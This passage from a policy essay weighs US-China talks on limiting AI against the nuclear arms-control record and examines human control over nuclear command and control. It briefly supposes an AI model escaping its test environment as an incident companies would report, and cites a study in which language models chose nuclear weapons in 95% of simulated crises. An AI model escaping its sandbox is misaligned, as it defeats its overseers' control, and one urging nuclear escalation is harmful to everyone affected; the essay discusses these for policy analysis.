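China has similar reasons to refuse limits on AI and limits on warheads. It trails the United States in advanced chips and the most capable models, and a freeze would make that gap last. But a ceiling slightly above today's best models would let Chinese companies catch up, as Dodge and Hochberg fear. Each government can therefore expect the other to prefer a limit that serves its own interests.

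The United States and China disagree about who is gaining. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. If both governments expect to be stronger next year, each has a reason to wait.

An alert about an accident does not change who is ahead, which may be why an incident channel was among the first things the two countries could agree on. But even talking can favour one side. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former US officials argue the dialogue gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Bell argues much the same about nuclear treaties, saying they gave the United States intelligence it could not get otherwise. A Chinese official could take either statement as a reason to say less.

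Bell's approach to China's nuclear forces would suggest putting the weaker side's grievance on the agenda. For AI, that grievance is American chip restrictions. Washington left them out of the September talks, and new restrictions caused friction just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Leaving the restrictions out probably made it easier to agree on the incident channel. They will be harder to leave out of any negotiation over limits, because chips are what China most wants and what inspectors would most need to count.

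### Companies outside the room

Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and could bring their own experts to negotiations. Kissinger and Allison list this first among the differences between the two technologies, and expect fiercely competing companies to give too little weight to national interests. Pettyjohn told the May panel that technologies from the commercial sector are harder to control. The P5 Process has no role for companies, and Bell has not said how she would include them.

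An incident channel between the United States and China would depend on companies reporting incidents to their own governments. A government can detect a missile launch with its own satellites, but it may learn that a model has escaped its test environment only if the company reports it. Each country would need a domestic rule requiring companies to report such incidents quickly, so that its officials had information to share.

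Some of the people with that knowledge want governments to act. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The letter shows that many insiders support the idea of international restraint. It does not commit their employers to anything, and a government would still have to persuade China.

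Kissinger and Allison suggest a way to bring such people in. Washington and Beijing would set up an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists, chosen for their judgement and without formal government endorsement, to inform the leaders' discussions. Unofficial meetings of this kind already exist in other fields. They would suit Bell's belief in scientific exchange, and they let scientists explore an idea without committing a government to it. But AI scientists who work for competing companies have commercial secrets to protect, so they may be less free to talk.

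### Talks that go nowhere

Sceptics can find plenty of support in the nuclear record. In September 2023 the United States sent Russia proposals for what might follow New START. Russia rejected them three months later, citing American support for Ukraine. Stewart said Russia had also kept the treaty's commission from meeting, and she accused it of using the treaty as "some sort of blackmail". China took part in talks in November 2023 but brought no proposals, and its arsenal kept growing. A government can use talks this way to look responsible while doing what it had already planned.

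Stalling could do more damage with AI than with nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison argue that AI is moving too fast for lengthy negotiations and that restraints have to come before states build it into their security systems. China might add a few hundred warheads during two years of fruitless meetings, but AI can go through several generations of models in that time.

Bell replies that waiting is worse. The biggest mistake, she said of China's nuclear forces, would be to assume that talks will be easier at some future date: "It will only get worse from here on out." Her reason is that with three large nuclear powers instead of two, any change one makes in response to a second also affects the third, which then responds. Talks on AI could also get harder. Kissinger and Allison saw a "narrow window of opportunity" in 2023 because only the United States and China could train the most advanced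 models, and every country that joins them will make an agreement harder to reach.

This is a strong argument for starting early, but it does not show that talks slow anyone down. A rival can gain by stalling if a government postpones safety rules at home or tolerates violations to keep the talks going. The United States has not made such concessions so far. It tightened its chip restrictions shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still used the meeting to ask for more coordination on AI.

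## Keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions

Arms control and AI overlap in nuclear command and control, which is the AI question Bell has addressed most precisely. In July 2024, as a US official, she told diplomats in Geneva that it was essential to draw a "clear red line" around human control. China and Russia have since made similar promises. How much such promises help depends on where AI could do harm, and the launch decision comes near the end of a long series of steps.

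### From the sensors to the launch order

The chain begins with satellites and radars that watch for missile launches. In the United States, computers already do much of this work. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the US Joint Staff, thinks AI could improve it by comparing new readings with records of past launches and with intelligence on the enemy's readiness. His paper appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report by the think tank Federation of American Scientists on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists. Long expects the risk of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with the risk in the present system. But AI learns from past data, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that data from peacetime differ from data in a crisis.

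Even a much better warning system could be dangerous. If a real attack came on one day in a million and a false alarm on one day in 10,000, there would be 100 false alarms for every real attack. If AI removed nine in ten of them, there would still be ten for every real attack, so an officer who saw an alarm should still assume that it was probably false. But false alarms would come about once in 270 years instead of once in 27. An officer could spend a whole career without seeing one, and would find it harder to doubt an alarm if it came.

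Analysts then work out what the signals mean. Machine-learning tools already help sort US satellite images, because there are too many for people to examine. Long thinks such tools may prevent errors like the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

By contrast, in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, learned from unnamed sources that the report was false and that someone had used AI to produce it. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had generated it with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.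 Biddle's title overstates the danger, since stopping a ship need not lead to war, but both countries have nuclear weapons and the mistake happened under human supervision.

The president also needs advice, and the reference material for a nuclear decision is currently in a binder known as the Black Book. Long imagines replacing it first with the same pages on a tablet, then with links to databases, then with a program that works out what the president is trying to find, and finally with one that recommends courses of action. Each change looks reasonable on its own, but Long thinks each probably adds risk. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Daryl Kimball (2026), the head of the Arms Control Association, warns of "automation bias", the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer over their own judgement.

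Accurate advice can mislead too. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for Bell's Bulletin, describe a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants considered a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner and without further deaths of American troops. In one group, 31.6% supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. In a separate group, 27.6% supported a strike that would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. The experiment didn't involve AI, and a president in a crisis may not choose as survey participants do. Still, presenting the options together changed people's choices even though the numbers for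 each strike stayed the same, and a program that drafts options for a president could influence the decision in the same way.

The leader then has roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify a warning and choose a response, according to the AI Frontiers essay, and hypersonic weapons that steer around sensors could cut this to less than ten. AI could in principle restore some of that time by speeding up the analysis. People at the roundtable, like Pettyjohn on the May panel, feared that it would instead leave leaders less time. One panellist argued that delay is useful because it gives diplomats a chance to talk to the other side.

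Finally, the order has to reach the missile crews, submarines and bombers. Long sees little risk in using AI to find a working route for the message if an attack has damaged the network, but much more in letting it reassign targets when a missile fails. The Soviet Union went further and built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that, once activated, would enable a launch under certain conditions without further action by the leadership. According to Long, it did so because Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession, and civilians and the military did not trust each other enough to let lower commanders decide.

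### Petrov's doubt

In March 2026, Bell told web developers about Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in 1983 when the Soviet warning system signalled an incoming nuclear strike. According to Acquia, Petrov sensed that the data were wrong and broke protocol by disregarding the signal. The computer had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as missiles.

It is hard to know whether Petrov saved the world, as Acquia's post concludes he did, because a duty officer does not order a nuclear strike and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. One good decision does not show that people are reliable at this task, and people also handled the false report about the Chinese ship.

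The case is more useful as evidence about Petrov's job, which was to decide whether to believe a computer, not whether to use nuclear weapons. A government could replace officers like him with software and still truthfully say that a person controls the launch decision. Bell's example therefore supports a wider form of human control than the one the American and Chinese presidents agreed on in 2024, though this is an inference from the story that Acquia does not report her drawing.

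### Bell's remarks in Geneva

Bell's official statement on the subject is *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* (Bell, 2024), which she gave on 25 July 2024 during a meeting to prepare the next review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The German foreign ministry and the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, hosted the event to discuss the think tank's new framework for governments.

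The framework addresses the combined effect of several new technologies on nuclear decisions (Bianco and Paul, *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, 2024). Its first main tool is a checklist of open-ended questions that a government can use to look for risks in its own systems, including operational risks from human error and strategic risks to the balance of power. Its second is a set of guardrails, which range from staff training to unilateral pledges (European Leadership Network, *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)*, 2024). A government can do all this without negotiating with a rival or revealing secrets, but this also means a rival cannot tell whether the government answered the questions honestly.

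Bell began with the benefits of AI, which she said could make the world more stable by giving decision makers high-quality information or new ways to verify arms control agreements. She then restated a 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France to human control of nuclear decisions, and said that Washington had encouraged China and Russia to match it. The US government had also proposed human control to the P5 Process in 2023, along with crisis channels and launch notices for all five countries. The five had not reached consensus on any of these proposals.

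She also described what one country can do alone. Congress had ordered an independent "Failsafe" review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and related systems, and Bell said its findings would help prevent unauthorised or accidental use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, has since asked all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards and suggested such reviews as one way. NTI's *Support for Space Security and Stability* notes that these measures need no negotiation, treaty or verification.

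Almost all of this was US policy. Bell said "we" throughout, and the red line was two years old when she restated it. She did not endorse the framework, saying only that she looked forward to reviewing the report in more detail. She chose to tell the Petrov story 20 months later, when she no longer spoke for the government, which suggests that she personally believes in human control. But neither the speech nor the account of her keynote makes clear how much of the work leading up to a decision people should do themselves.

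### How the commitment spread

The promises differ in what they cover. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis, where Petrov worked. The promise still allows AI in that work as long as people stay involved.

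The Japan Times reported that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior official in Bell's bureau at the State Department, said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. China agreed to a narrower one that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi met and affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to official accounts quoted by Kimball. The statement was the first to include China, but it did not cover the information a leader uses to make that decision.

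Mexico then led an effort at the United Nations to cover the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. The General Assembly adopted its resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of these systems, including those that use AI, the United Nations reported. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that such systems will not on their own start a decision to use nuclear weapons. Eduardo Alcibiades Sánchez Kiesslich, a Mexican diplomat who helped write the resolution, was listed to speak with Bell at a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists event on the subject in February 2026.

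Every nuclear weapons state voted against the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. The United States voted no. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the United States also opposed a separate resolution on military AI, saying the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

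Despite these votes, the United States still promised in its 2026 report to the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep a person "in the loop" in all cases, both for informing the president's decisions and for carrying them out. Russia said in its report that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. The nuclear powers seem willing to describe their own policy of human control but not to let other states demand it of them.

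In September 2026 two Democrats in Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, asked President Trump to obtain a commitment from Xi that humans would control nuclear launches, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). The agreement Trump brought back from Shenzhen in November was broader and vaguer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, but he did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Also in November, Perry World House concluded in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction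 and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that governments had disavowed AI launches but had made no formal commitment to renounce them.

### What the promises leave out

Nobody outside a government can easily check whether it keeps such a promise. An inspector would have to study how orders pass through one of the most secret systems a state owns. It is also unclear what would count as breaking the promise. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, points out that there are no agreed definitions or means of holding anyone to account. A government could say it had kept its promise even if its president had only three minutes to approve a strike recommended by a computer, because the president would still be making the decision.

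Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Roberts that nuclear states have some agreement that AI should not decide on the use of nuclear weapons. He thinks the harder question is whether leaders in a crisis should receive an AI system's assessment of what is happening, and he sees "a riskier set of conversations" beginning about this kind of decision support. Such a use can easily look like an improvement. In her 2024 remarks, Bell's first example of how AI could help was better information for decision makers.

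A complete ban on AI advice would probably fail, because AI already helps process the images behind a human adviser's briefing. Narrower rules are more realistic. Kimball wants governments to keep AI warning systems physically disconnected from launch authority and AI away from the choice of nuclear targets. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that a tool approved for a minor task should need new tests and permission before anyone uses it for a more sensitive one. That would slow the drift from tablet to adviser that Long describes.

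The AI Frontiers essay argues that letting AI decide on a nuclear launch was never the main danger, because political leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives. In China, only one man can make it. Researchers found none for nuclear decisions among the more than 9,000 requests for AI projects that the Chinese military published. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would have handed the decision to AI anyway. Instead, the essay favors limiting hypersonic weapons, which shorten the time for a decision and, unlike software, are physical objects.

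Perimetr counts against part of this argument, because at least one government did build a machine that could take over from its leaders. Long thinks that a ruler who trusts no successor might be tempted to use AI in the same way. The essay is more convincing about the United States and China today. Its confidence that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice is less convincing, given what is known about automation bias. The essay cites a King's College London study in which language models chose nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That result matters a good deal if leaders ask similar models what to do, even if no model makes the decision.

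### What a promise can do without verification

A promise that nobody can check still has some value if a government has its own reasons to keep it. If China automated its launch decisions, the United States would be in more danger but would gain nothing obvious by doing the same. A country that cheats on a warhead limit, by contrast, may gain an advantage from the extra warheads. Verification therefore matters less for human control over launch than it did for New START. It matters more for AI advice, where each side may fear that the other will think and act faster, and the Pentagon already speaks of seeking a "decision advantage".

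A public commitment also helps people inside a government who want it to keep its word. In 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI must not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decisions. Lieu and Markey could then ask Trump to seek from China what US policy already required at home. Chatham House suggests extending the Biden–Xi agreement to all nuclear-armed states or, if a joint statement is too ambitious, having leaders make their own declarations. Each declaration would give other governments something specific to ask about in the sustained talks that Bell wants.

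Researchers at Perry World House are fairly optimistic about such talks. They argue that worry about AI has created momentum for cooperation that nuclear diplomacy lacks. They also argue that rapid changes in AI don't rule out agreements, because armed forces take years rather than months to absorb the technology. This is plausible for a nuclear command system that has taken generations to build, but less reassuring about an analyst with a chatbot, who needed no new command system to produce the report on the Chinese ship.

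A promise of human control is harder to keep outside nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, US forces used AI to track and assign targets in the 2026 war with Iran, and struck more than 10,000 in the first four weeks, an average of about one every four minutes. Many officers can share the work of approving strikes, but an army that checks each one carefully will be slower than an enemy that does not. The Trump–Xi understanding may avoid this problem by applying only to "major" operations, but then it would not cover most uses of military AI.

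Civilian AI has no single act like a nuclear launch that everyone can recognise, and many companies develop it. A similar norm could still work for a few uses that hardly anyone wants. The Federation of American Scientists suggests, for example, that AI companies rule out the use of their systems for nuclear launch authority. A company would probably keep that promise because it would lose little business by doing so. Promises to slow down or limit its main products would cost it far more, and other companies would want some way to check that it was keeping them.
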